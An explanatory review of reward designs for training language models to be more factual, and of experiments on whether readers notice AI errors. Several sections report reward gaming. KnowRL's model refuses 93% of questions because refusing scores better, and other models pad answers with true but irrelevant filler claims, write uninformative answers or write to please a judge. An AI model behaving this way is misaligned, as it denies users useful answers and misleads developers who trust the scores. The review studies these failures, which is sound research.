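If VeriScore extracts T claims from an answer and finds support for F of them, the reward is

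reward = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if a judge prefers the answer, otherwise 0).

An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The three terms work as follows:

- F/(T + 1) is close to the factual precision, so it penalises unsupported claims. Adding 1 avoids division by zero and also makes very short answers less attractive. One supported claim out of one earns 0.50, while 20 out of 20 earn 0.95.
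- The logarithm discourages thin answers by paying for each supported claim, though each one adds less than the one before.
- The judge is there to block off-topic facts. It is the untrained model, which writes its own answer to the question and then decides which of the two is better.

Early experiments showed the need for a judge. When the team asked a model "Who is Leon Wildes?", it replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and precise but contained almost no information about Wildes.

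The table below applies the formula to three answers with invented claim counts. It uses two of the weights the team tried, λ = 0.01 and μ = 0.1.

| Answer | Supported claims | Precision | Judge prefers it | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safe fact about Wildes | 1 of 1 | 1.00 | no | 0.51 |
| A short biography with some errors | 8 of 12 | 0.67 | yes | 0.74 |
| A lecture on immigration law | 39 of 40 | 0.98 | no | 0.99 |

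The lecture still gets the higher reward because the judge's approval is worth only 0.1. That is enough to decide between answers of similar precision, but not to outweigh a large difference in precision.

Xilun Chen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on six sets of questions. The share of unsupported claims fell from 55.0% to 31.9%, and the average number of supported claims rose by 23%. GPT-4o rated the trained model's answers better than the original model's 54.4% of the time, so there was no sign that the answers became less helpful.

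The model behind these headline results had λ set to 0, which switches the detail term off. The team also tried other weights:

| Terms in the reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | | | 45.0% | 23.5 | |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
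| Precision and judge | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model with the highest precision gave the answers that GPT-4o rated lowest. It had padded them with general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. A developer who looked only at the VeriScore results would have thought this model much better than the main one.

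Even the reward for precision alone increased the number of supported claims, so the model didn't use the shortcut of writing very little. That number had dropped earlier, to 17.5 per answer, when the team first trained the model on selected examples of its own writing.

In one example, the headline model was asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York. Before training, it invented a founder, a figure for annual emergency visits and a psychiatric career there for the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. After training, it left all of these out and added the hospital's address. It also wrote vaguer sentences, such as one about the hospital adapting to the needs of the city.

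No person checked the results. VeriScore was both the reward and the main test, although the team ran it with different models for each. They acknowledge that training may have tailored the trained model to VeriScore's quirks.

### Testing five methods again

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce this method, which they call FactGRPO, along with four others. They published their findings in October 2026. None of the five reproduced in full, but parts of them did:

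| Method | What the training rewards | What held up | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | answers with higher factual precision | a gain on biographies, about half the published size | helpfulness: a 37.7% win rate against standard training, not 51.2% |
| FactAlign | answers and sentences that pass SAFE's checks | the released model beat its starting point by 2.7 points of F1@100 | a retrained version, without some of the original data, lost 2.6 points |
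| KnowRL | correct short answers, refusals and supported reasoning | the released model's higher accuracy on the questions it attempts | the number of correct answers, which fell |
| FactGRPO | the three-term reward | a slight rise in precision | the size of the rise, and the gain in detail |
| FAITH | answers suited to what the model seems to know | small gains on two of four question sets | refusals, which never occurred |

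KnowRL shows how a score can rise while a model becomes less useful. Its reward includes 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, an attempt scores 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 on average, so refusing scores higher whenever p is below two-thirds. The released model declined 93% of 500 factual questions, up from 10% before training. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

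Amatya and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B with each method and compared the results on the same tests. These are the figures for 490 biographies:

| Model | Claims per biography | Precision | Precision after removing irrelevant claims | F1@20 after removing irrelevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 |
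| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 0.036 |

Across the four tests, only two gains over the untrained model were statistically significant. One was FAITH's precision in the fourth column, which came from biographies of about three words each. The other was FactGRPO's gain of 0.017 in the last column, which was no longer significant when the researchers used a slightly different target number of claims.

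This test of FactGRPO was much smaller than the original experiment, though. It ran for 400 training steps, about a tenth of the published number, and trained a small add-on to the model instead of adjusting all its weights. The average reward hardly changed, from 0.704 in the first 80 steps to 0.718 in the last 80. Amatya and colleagues accept that the run tests the reduced training budget and not the method itself. They also trained each method only once, on one small base model, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs or whether larger models would benefit more.

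*Only Say What You Know* also tests the three-term reward, but it proposes a rival method, so its researchers had a reason to want the older one to look weak. In their test on Llama 3.1 8B, the reward raised recall at K from 67.7% to 80.6%, while average precision was almost unchanged, at 62.9% before and 63.0% after. The trained model made more supported claims, with about the same share of errors. This improved F1@K, but it wasn't the large fall in hallucinations that the Meta team reported.

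### True but irrelevant claims

VeriScore doesn't check whether a claim answers the question. In the reproduction, 36% of FactGRPO's biographies contained at least one claim that was supported but irrelevant, which Amatya and colleagues call a filler claim. Several resembled the answer about Leon Wildes:

| Person requested | What the model wrote about | Precision term, F/(T + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Diego Suarez, a garden designer | what garden designers do | 0.93 |
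| Shaolin, a humorist | the Shaolin Temple | 0.84 |
| Kubota Beisen, an artist | Japanese art of the period | 0.74 |
| Rangi Te Kanawa | the singer Kiri Te Kanawa | 0.67 |

These examples come from a first run that left out the judge by mistake. A second run included the judge but showed no measurable benefit. The judge preferred the new answers about a third of the time, which added only 0.03 to the average reward. In both runs, biographies with more filler claims tended to earn higher rewards.

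It is less clear that the reward caused the filler. The 36% is at the low end for methods that write long answers, which range up to 46%. Removing irrelevant claims also lowered the untrained model's precision on biographies by 7 points and FactGRPO's by only 4, though on general requests for factual information the untrained model lost 13 points and FactGRPO lost 15. The reward clearly favors filler, but 400 steps may have been too few for the model to learn to exploit this.

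The language model that labelled claims as relevant or irrelevant was also too strict. When two human annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 99% of its "relevant" labels but only 55% of its "irrelevant" ones, so the true amount of filler is probably lower than these figures.

### Errors in the reward itself

The same study tested VeriScore's reliability by checking the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. Precision fell by about 20 points for the models that write long answers. Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web supported. FactGRPO also went from just below the untrained model to significantly above it. No training method had shifted the precision of long biographies by more than 7 points, so the choice of evidence affected precision more than the training method did.

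To check VeriScore's verdicts, two of the researchers independently labelled 300 claims using the search results. They agreed on 78% of the claims that both could judge, and VeriScore matched their shared verdict 84% of the time. It was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected.

About 97% of the claims that VeriScore accepted had support, but so did about 35% of those it rejected. If these rates applied to an answer in which VeriScore accepted 35% of the claims, the share with support would be 0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35, or about 57%. The rates come from only 203 claims on which both annotators agreed, so this estimate is a rough guide to the size of the problem and should not be used to correct scores.

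When used as a training signal, a detector with this pattern seldom rewards false claims but often penalizes true ones. This should train a model to favor facts that are easy to find in search results over obscure ones, even obscure ones it can state accurately. The reward is also noisy. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it extracted identical lists of claims less than half the time.

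### One mark for the whole answer

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Tong Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) replaced the percentage with a binary score called Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward. Before training, they searched the web for each question and saved up to ten pages. During training, they retrieved the eight most relevant passages from those pages, and Qwen3-32B compared the whole answer with them. The reward was 1 if Qwen3-32B found no contradictions and 0 otherwise.

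With a binary reward, a model cannot raise the score of a flawed answer by padding it with true sentences. Suppose an answer has 19 supported claims and one contradicted claim. Adding 20 true sentences would raise its precision from 95% to 98%, but its binary reward would stay at 0 until the model removed or corrected the error. The binary check is also two to four times faster because it skips claim extraction.

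The binary reward also has weaknesses. An answer with one wrong date gets 0, the same as an answer that is wrong throughout. "I don't know" gets full reward, and so does a made-up claim that the saved pages don't mention. This last weakness could be serious, because search results neither confirm nor contradict most of the claims that VeriScore counts as unsupported.

The researchers compared the reward with two alternatives on Qwen3-8B. The last column shows AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to judge the general quality of answers.

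| Reward | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong answers to short questions | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| General quality, rated by a language model | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

VeriScore reduced errors almost as much in long answers, but the writing got worse, much as it did in the Meta team's tests without a judge. The binary reward avoided most of that loss. In biographies, it cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of supported claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model had mainly dropped wrong claims. Unsupported claims fell even though the reward penalizes only contradictions, so the model can't simply have switched to made-up claims that were impossible to contradict.

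Two safeguards helped prevent shortcuts. The first was a penalty, subtracted from the reward, that grew as the model's behaviour moved away from the original model's. When the researchers made this penalty too small, the model wrote brief, uninformative answers that rarely contained an error. The second was to stop training if the score on any test of general ability fell by more than 10%.

The pass-or-fail reward and the whole-answer check both seem to matter. When Tong Chen and colleagues converted VeriScore to pass or fail with a 50% threshold, answer quality still dropped. When they had Qwen3-32B rate the whole answer from 0 to 10, the model being trained learned to write in a style that Qwen3-32B scored highly.

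*Only Say What You Know* also tested the binary reward on Qwen3-8B but did not reproduce the large gains. Average precision rose only from 60.2% to 62.7%, and precision on biographies fell from 30.7% to 29.6%. Tong Chen and colleagues had reported that the share of unsupported claims in biographies fell from 76.2% to 45.8% with the same model. The two teams used different systems to check the claims, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Differences in training could explain it, and neither result settles how well the reward would work for other teams.

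### A checklist instead of a search

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, designed a reward at Baidu that needs no search during training. It encourages a model to state what it already knows and leave out the rest. The team does the checking beforehand:

1. The untrained model answers each question eight times.
2. A language model extracts the claims from all eight answers.
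3. A detector compares each claim with Wikipedia.
4. The supported claims, minus duplicates and trivial ones, become a checklist for that question.
5. The supported and contradicted claims from all the questions are used to train a small "truthfulness" model, which estimates whether a claim is true without looking anything up.

The reward combines three main scores. Recall is the share of checklist items that the answer states correctly. Checklist precision is the same share, but counting only the items that the answer states or contradicts. Truthfulness is the small model's average rating of all the claims in the answer. The best version weighted these scores ¼, ¼ and ½, with smaller adjustments for format, length and general quality.

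Suppose a checklist has ten facts, and an answer states six correctly, contradicts two and omits two. Recall is 0.60 and checklist precision is 0.75. If the average truthfulness rating is 0.80, the main part of the reward is ¼ × 0.60 + ¼ × 0.75 + ½ × 0.80 = 0.74. If the checklist were about Leon Wildes and the answer discussed only immigration law in general, the recall and precision terms would add nothing, but the answer could still receive the half of the reward that comes from truthfulness.

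The team trained Qwen2.5-14B with different versions of the reward. LongWiki and LongFact are sets of questions that call for long answers. The last column compares each trained model with the original.

| Reward | Precision on LongWiki | Recall at 32 on LongWiki | Preferred to the untrained model on LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 66.1% | |
| FActScore | 47.3% | 53.2% | 54.7% |
| Checklist only | 42.4% | 67.8% | 95.0% |
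| Truthfulness only | 72.4% | 36.9% | 36.8% |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 55.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone produced cautious answers that omitted a lot, while rewarding the checklist alone produced fuller answers that were no more accurate. Using both improved precision without reducing recall. The very high figures in the last column are less meaningful than they seem, because the untrained model had not yet learned to follow instructions and worked from ten examples in its prompt.

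Calculating the rewards took 127 seconds per training step, compared with 1,056 seconds for FActScore. Preparation took about 20 hours, but the team can reuse the checklists and the truthfulness model in later runs.

The checklist contains only facts that the untrained model already produced, so this method can't teach a model anything new, and facts missing from Wikipedia can't get onto the list. The truthfulness model rates claims without any evidence, so a model that trains against it for long enough might find false claims that it rates highly. Li and colleagues found gains on tests that do look up evidence, which suggests that this had not become a major problem in their runs.

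## Experiments on whether readers notice errors

A detector counts the errors in a text regardless of whether readers would notice them. But an error does harm only if a reader misses it and acts on it in a way that matters. A model that makes fewer errors can therefore do more harm if its errors are harder to spot.

Suppose system A makes 2 errors per 100 answers and system B makes 4 (all figures here are invented). Readers catch only 10% of A's errors, which are small and plausible, but 70% of B's, which are cruder.

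| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per 100 answers | 2 | 4 |
| Share that readers catch | 10% | 70% |
| Errors caught | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Errors left unnoticed | 1.8 | 1.2 |

A perfect detector would rank A first because A makes fewer errors, but readers miss a third fewer errors in B's answers. A would have to make only about 1.3 errors per 100 answers to match B on unnoticed errors.

The chain from error to harm is a product of four numbers:

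expected harm per answer = e · (1 − c) · r · h

Here e is the number of errors per answer, c is the share that readers catch, r is the share of the uncaught errors that they act on, and h is the average harm when they do. Detectors estimate e. Severity tiers, like those for invented prescription entries, are a rough guide to h. Researchers have to study readers to estimate c and r.

The formula omits the effort of catching errors, which is greater for B's readers. It also doesn't show that e and c are probably connected. If better models mostly stop making crude errors, the remaining errors will be harder to catch, and harm will fall more slowly than the error rate. Most of the cardiology errors that Masimov and colleagues found were near misses, which few readers would question.

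### Small errors, large errors and warnings

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested how well people spot errors without help. They had GPT-3.5 answer 54 general questions in three ways: correctly, with a minor error, and with a major error. For example, one correct answer gave a colour as white. The version with a minor error changed this to a "pale violet hue", and the version with a major error changed it to neon green and claimed that space agencies kept it secret.

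The researchers recruited 419 people in the United States, who each read 18 answers, six of each kind, and rated their accuracy from 1 to 5. About half of them saw a warning, modelled on ChatGPT's own, that the answers might contain inaccurate information. A rating of 1 or 2 for a wrong answer counted as catching the error.

| | Caught without a warning | Caught with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 25.3% | 31.8% |
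| Major errors | 48.4% | 57.4% |

Clicking at random would have caught 40%, so readers did worse than chance on minor errors even with the warning. Correct answers received an average rating of about 4.0 in both groups, so the warning did not make readers suspicious of everything. But its effect was small, accounting for about 1% of the variation in the ratings of minor errors and 2% for major ones.

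Participants could also like, dislike or share each answer. Those who saw the warning disliked more of the wrong answers, but they liked and shared them about as often as the others. So the warning slightly changed people's opinions of the answers and had even less effect on what they did with them.

Later evidence on warnings is also discouraging. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies relevant to chatbots offered by companies, hospitals and other organisations. General warnings were among the easiest measures to adopt but had the weakest and most mixed effects. In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, for example, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students took diagnostic advice.

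Readers can't use a notice that appears with every answer to tell which answers are wrong. More specific information may work better. According to the review, Cabrera, Perer and Hong told people where an AI system tended to fail, which helped them find its errors in three kinds of task.

### Search results next to the answer

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, gave readers evidence instead of a warning. GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 wrote the answers, again in correct, slightly wrong and badly wrong versions. The 560 participants each rated nine answers, three of each kind, under one of three conditions:

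- The control group saw only the questions and answers.
- The second group also saw screenshots of the top three Google results for each question.
- The third group had to run a search themselves, starting from a ready-made query, and upload a screenshot of what they found.

The table gives the average ratings out of 5.

| Group | Correct answers | Minor errors | Major errors | Opinion of the system |
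|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 | 3.55 |
| Results shown | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 | 3.34 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 | 3.33 |

Search results lowered readers' ratings of wrong answers by roughly a third of a standard deviation, whether readers ran the search themselves or were shown the results. Only those who ran their own search also rated correct answers higher. The gap between ratings of correct answers and ratings of answers with minor errors, which measures how well readers told them apart, was 0.32 points in the control group, 0.62 among readers who were shown results and 0.74 among those who searched themselves.

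Even so, the average rating for minor errors stayed above 3, the middle of the scale. Poor search results can't explain much of this, because about 91% of the result sets contained at least one correct answer. Some readers must have had the right answer on the screen and still accepted the wrong one. Others may have rated the answer fairly, since an answer with one small error can be mostly right.

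The search results also lowered people's opinion of the system by about 0.2 points, although they made it more useful for finding the truth. Nahar and colleagues describe this as a dilemma for developers. A company that helps users catch errors may get worse reviews. Opinions could also have dropped because the extra reading annoyed participants, who had no personal reason to want the right answer.

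This experiment either gave people the evidence or required them to find it, so it measured how well they use evidence but not how often they would choose to look for it.

### What experts look at

Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, watched ten scientists and engineers judge answers about their own papers. Each expert chose three papers and wrote 12 questions. A system built on Mixtral 8x7B, a small open model from 2023, searched the papers and answered the questions.

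The experts first read the answers and commented aloud on anything they found wrong. They then went through the answers again with a checklist of possible errors.

| Kind of error | Experts who noted it unprompted | Experts who newly noted it with the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading of the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong details in a broadly correct answer | 8 | 2 |
| Invented page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
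| Invented citation details | 1 | 8 |

All ten experts noticed unprompted when the system misunderstood their work. Only one noticed an invented citation detail, and that was because the system had got the expert's own name wrong. With the checklist, another eight found such errors according to the paper's table, but its text lists only five.

The experts compared the answers with what they knew, which included the results of their own experiments. But few people remember the page numbers or digital identifiers of papers, even their own. A program that looks up each reference can easily find errors in these details, though detectors still have trouble with subtle misreadings. An expert with such a program would probably catch more errors than either would alone, but this study did not test the combination.

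Martin-Boyle and colleagues do not report how many answers contained invented citation details, so the share that each expert missed is unknown. In an earlier phase with the same system, they had found that such inventions were pervasive. Every expert used the checklist only after reading the answers once, so the second reading may also have helped by itself.

### Doubting, checking and relying

When a chatbot gives the wrong dose for a medicine, the reader may never doubt the answer, or may doubt it but take the dose anyway. They may also check it in an old leaflet that repeats the mistake. A reader who ignores the answer altogether avoids the harm without finding the error.

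Blanchard and colleagues use three terms to keep these cases apart:

- Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need checking.
- Verification is checking it against another source. An attempt can fail to reveal the error, so they recommend recording attempts and successes separately.
- Reliance is whether the answer affects what the person decides.

By their classification, all 18 studies examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. So if a warning changes people's decisions, it is usually unclear whether they doubted the answers more, checked them more or ignored more of them.

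People can distrust a source or doubt a statement and still be misled. In an experiment by Spearing and colleagues, a message that discredited AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of specific false statements. Liu, Zhou and colleagues recorded how 77 people worked with a model that gave them plausible misinformation. Some of those who relied on the model too much hesitated over a false statement and then accepted it.

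*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani et al., 2025) measured how often people tried to verify answers. The researchers invited 303 people to ask GPT-4 ten questions of their choice and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw the top results of a web search as citations, while others saw unrelated links from earlier participants' questions.

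Participants trusted answers more when they had citations, and one citation raised trust as much as five. Irrelevant citations raised trust less than relevant ones. Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%), and just hovering over a citation number to see the web address counted as a check. When participants did check irrelevant citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers without citations.

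People also gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. Ding and colleagues take this as support for the idea that trusting something means not monitoring it. Checking could also have lowered trust, and their design cannot separate the two explanations. They did not record which answers were wrong, so the greater trust in unchecked answers may often have been deserved.

Other evidence is more favourable to citations. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues found that sources reduced people's reliance on incorrect answers, according to Blanchard and colleagues. The two results are compatible because a citation makes an answer look better to everyone but also makes it easier to reject for readers who follow the link. The overall effect therefore depends on how many readers follow the link.

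Appropriate reliance means following correct output and rejecting incorrect output, so less reliance is not always an improvement. If a warning lowers the share of correct advice people follow from 90% to 70%, and the share of incorrect advice from 60% to 40%, they accept less bad advice but also reject more good advice, and the gap between the two rates is still 30 points. Bo, Wan and Anderson found something like this when they tested a disclaimer, highlights on uncertain words, and advice that only implied its conclusion. According to the review, each reduced overreliance in at least some settings, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance. Some participants became more confident after relying on the system when they shouldn't have.

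### Showing readers what the detector found

A detector could help where a general warning fails, because it points to a specific passage. In *GenAudit*, Krishna, Ramprasad and colleagues (2024) tested a tool that compares a text with its reference document. It marks unsupported words in red, suggests replacements in green, and links each sentence to its supporting evidence in the document.

The researchers had GPT-3.5 summarise news articles and then insert errors into the summaries. They gave 23 candidates a trial task and kept the four who did best. These four checked 96 summaries, half of them with the tool's output, and had three minutes for each. They found 62.2% of the wrong words without the tool and 79.4% with it.

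The share of errors left unnoticed fell by almost half, from 37.8% to 20.6%, a much larger effect than any warning has had. But the four participants were skilled, knew that their job was to find errors, and had the document in front of them. The study also doesn't report how many correct words they wrongly changed, or separate the effect of the red marks from that of the links to evidence.

Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, studied how much detail a display of hallucination risk should contain. They had GPT-5 write documents about fictional companies, so that nobody could already know the facts, and then questions and answers about the documents. They planted up to two errors in each answer, one that contradicted the document and one that the document did not support. They also used GPT-5 as the detector.

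Twelve people read 80 answers each, 20 with each type of display. They could open the documents with a button. A three-question quiz about the documents' contents appeared next to each answer, and they had five minutes to read the answer and complete the quiz.

| Display | Quiz questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No highlights | 78.1% |
| Suspect sentences in one colour | 84.4% |
| Different colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 87.5% |
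| Two colours and a short explanation of each flag | 86.9% |

The quiz measures what readers believe at the end, which is a closer measure of harm than the number of errors they find. Highlights cut the share of wrong beliefs from 21.9% to between 12.5% and 15.6%. The only clear improvement came from going from no highlights to one colour. Twelve people are too few to tell whether the second colour or the explanations help further.

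### Explanations and scores that readers like

The participants nevertheless ranked more detailed displays as more useful, with explanations first. Kamei and colleagues call the difference between what people preferred and what helped them a performance-perception gap, although they did not test whether the same people showed both.

Readers may rely on explanations instead of checking the documents. Participants opened the documents about 12 times per 20 answers with two colours alone, and nine times when they also had explanations. The statistical evidence for a difference is weak, and participants may not have read the documents they opened. But some wrote that the explanations saved them effort or let them answer at once. Relying on an explanation is harmless when it is right. In a related result, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues found that a model's explanations of its own answers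 increased people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers.

The danger is greater if the detector is poor, as an earlier tool shows. HILL, a 2024 interface for ChatGPT, adds a confidence score, links to sources and a list of possible hallucinations. It works without a reference document. The model that wrote the answer, GPT-3.5, also looks for errors in it and rates its accuracy. A formula combines these results with a few others into the confidence score.

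Its developers tested it on 128 questions:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 24 | 14 | 38 |
| Correct answers | 28 | 62 | 90 |

The detection rate was 63%, and fewer than half of the flags were right. The confidence score averaged 83.8 for correct answers and 82.4 for wrong ones, so it was nearly useless for telling them apart.

In a survey of 17 users, the average validity rating was still higher for HILL's output (6.0 out of 7) than for ordinary ChatGPT's (4.8). In interviews, users often described the confidence score as the most important feature. One said that a score of 77 would be too low to rely on, which would be reasonable if the score were well calibrated, but it is not.

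HILL's developers did not measure whether it helped anyone catch an error. A survey of this kind is poor evidence that it did, because people can be satisfied with a tool that makes their decisions worse. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues in which people shopping for a car enjoyed searching more with a language model, even when their decisions were less accurate.

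### False alarms and missed errors

The highlights in the quiz experiment were unusually accurate. Measured against labels set when the texts were constructed, GPT-5 flagged all 104 sentences with errors and wrongly flagged only 19 of the 501 without errors. Few working detectors come close to this accuracy, and the task was easier than most because the errors were planted.

Kamei and colleagues therefore tested the effect of wrong highlights. The same 12 people read another 20 answers in the two-colour display, ten of which had the detector's labels deliberately reversed. They answered 90.0% of the quiz questions correctly when the labels were right and 78.6% when the labels were reversed, about the same as the 78.1% for no highlights.

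This test isn't evidence that bad highlights are useless rather than harmful. It used different answers from the other tests, and these may have been harder. Everyone also took it last, when they were tired or had learned to distrust the colours. Reversing the labels mixes false alarms with missed errors, so the result doesn't show which of them misled people.

In practice, a far larger share of flags would be false alarms. About one sentence in six in these texts contained an error, and 85% of the flags were correct. If only one sentence in 100 contained an error, about 21% of the same detector's flags would be correct. Readers who check four false alarms for every real error might soon ignore the highlights or start rejecting correct statements. None of these experiments has tested readers when most flags are false alarms.

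Developers can choose between the two kinds of mistake to some extent. On summaries with natural errors, GenAudit marked about 40% of the wrong words, and 95% of its marks were right. Krishna and colleagues found a way to mark 60% of the wrong words, but then only 40% of the marks were right. In 1,000 words with 40 wrong ones, that works out as follows:

| Setting | Wrong words marked | Correct words marked | Wrong words missed |
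|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 16 | 1 | 24 |
| Thorough | 24 | 36 | 16 |

The researchers suggest that people who check texts may prefer the thorough setting because they don't want to miss anything. This may be true of professional checkers, but casual readers could find it hard to trust a page with 36 false marks. The researchers tested participants only with the tool's ordinary output, so it is not known how readers would respond to the thorough setting.

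With the cautious setting, the tool misses 24 of the 40 wrong words, and the main risk is that readers who see a few red marks take the unmarked text as verified. The survey of HILL's users gives some support for this concern. They were less critical of statements presented as facts in HILL than in ordinary ChatGPT (3.8 against 5.1 on the 7-point scale), although HILL had missed 14 of the 38 wrong answers in its test.

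The results for GenAudit suggest less of a problem, at least for careful checkers. On news articles of the same kind, the tool had marked 55% of the wrong words. Without the tool, the four checkers found 62.2% of them. If they had accepted every correct mark and searched the rest of the text equally well, they would have found about 83% (0.55 + 0.45 × 0.622), or 77% if the tool marked only its overall average of 40%. With the tool, they found 79.4%, so there is no sign that they stopped reading the unmarked text. This check is rough because the tool may have marked a different share of the planted errors, and some of its marks were probably on errors that people would have found anyway.

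A direct test would compare how often people catch an unmarked error when other sentences in the text are marked with how often they catch it when the same text has no marks. The quiz experiment could not test this directly because the detector had marked every sentence that contained an error.

*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) provides some evidence from another field on how people react when they discover that a detector has missed something. It studied a detector meant to remind users before an AI agent disclosed something private. The 56 users whose private information the detector missed trusted the agent 0.58 points less, on a 7-point scale, than the 92 for whom it caught everything. The analysis was exploratory, and only three users had a false alarm, too few to draw conclusions about the effect of false alarms.

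Those users had labelled the private items themselves, so they could recognise a miss. Someone reading about an unfamiliar subject usually can't. A factual error detector can therefore miss errors for a long time without losing its users' trust.

### Alerted readers, frequent errors and low stakes

The conditions in these experiments differ from ordinary use in ways that affect the catch rate.

| Experiment | Readers | Texts with an error | Task |
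|---|---|---|---|
| Nahar and colleagues, warnings | 419 | 12 of every 18 | rate accuracy |
| Nahar and colleagues, search results | 560 | 6 of every 9 | rate accuracy |
| Krishna and colleagues | 4 | all, by design | find errors |
| Kamei and colleagues | 12 | 63 of 100 | answer a quiz |

In all four experiments, most of the texts contained an error, whereas OpenAI reports a major error in only 5.8% of GPT-5.2's answers. People who keep finding errors will keep looking for them, but someone who has read 50 good answers in a row has little reason to doubt the next one.

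The tasks also told people what to look for. In earlier research that Nahar and colleagues cite, people who had rated the accuracy of just one unrelated headline were better at telling true headlines from false ones afterwards. Both effects suggest that readers catch fewer errors in everyday use than in experiments.

Low stakes, however, could have led participants to catch fewer errors than readers normally would. Participants in the two rating experiments received about $3 to $4 whether or not their ratings were right. A patient reading about their own medicine, or a lawyer who has to sign a court filing, has a much stronger reason to check. They may also know more about the subject than someone given a random question. It is therefore hard to say how far the true catch rate is from the experimental one, or even whether it is lower.

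The citation experiment came closer to ordinary use, because people asked their own questions and nobody told them to look for errors. They checked about one answer in ten. But they still had nothing at stake, and most of them didn't need the answers.

Blanchard and colleagues summarise a study with a more realistic task by Bean, Payne and colleagues, who gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical cases and asked them what might be wrong and what to do. The language models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when working alone. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used whatever resources they normally would. The models made the errors themselves, but the cases were fictional. Much of the drop in performance came from how people and models interacted, which testing the model alone cannot measure.

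Researchers plant so many errors partly because studying rare ones would require far more reading. To distinguish a catch rate of 25.3% from one of 31.8%, the difference that the warning made for minor errors, an experiment needs about 750 errors in each group. This assumes the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and that each error is an independent test. About 125 readers per group are enough if each reader sees six minor errors. If there were only one error in every 50 answers, each group would have to read about 37,500 answers.

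## Surveys, usage data and incidents from everyday use

Surveys and usage data cover people who use chatbots for their own purposes, but this data rarely shows which answers were wrong. Published incidents document errors in detail, but only those that somebody found.

### How often people say they check

Two surveys cited in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) suggest that most people seldom check AI output. In a global study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying its accuracy, and over half reported mistakes at work from relying on it too much. In EY's AI Sentiment Index 2025, fewer than a third of users regularly verified AI-generated content, and in Germany only 27% did.

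Both figures count people rather than answers, so someone who checks nine answers out of ten could still belong to the 66% for relying on the tenth without verifying it. The meaning of the EY figure depends on the word "regularly", which Ryser and colleagues include in one place and omit in another. The omission makes it sound as if two-thirds of users never check anything.

Their own survey shows how much the wording matters. In December 2024 and January 2025, 192 people answered questions online about their use of ChatGPT. Most of the questions were open, so people could describe their habits in their own words. The 187 who used such tools fell into three groups:

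| How they verify answers | Share |
|---|---|
| Always | 38% |
| Selectively, depending on the situation | 51% |
| Never | 11% |

The share of people who "don't check" is therefore 11% if that means never checking and 62% if it means not always checking. The second figure is close to KPMG's 66%, so the two surveys may reflect much the same behaviour, although they covered different people. Ryser and colleagues recruited through their university, LinkedIn and emails, almost entirely in Germany and Switzerland, and 82% of the users already knew about hallucinations.

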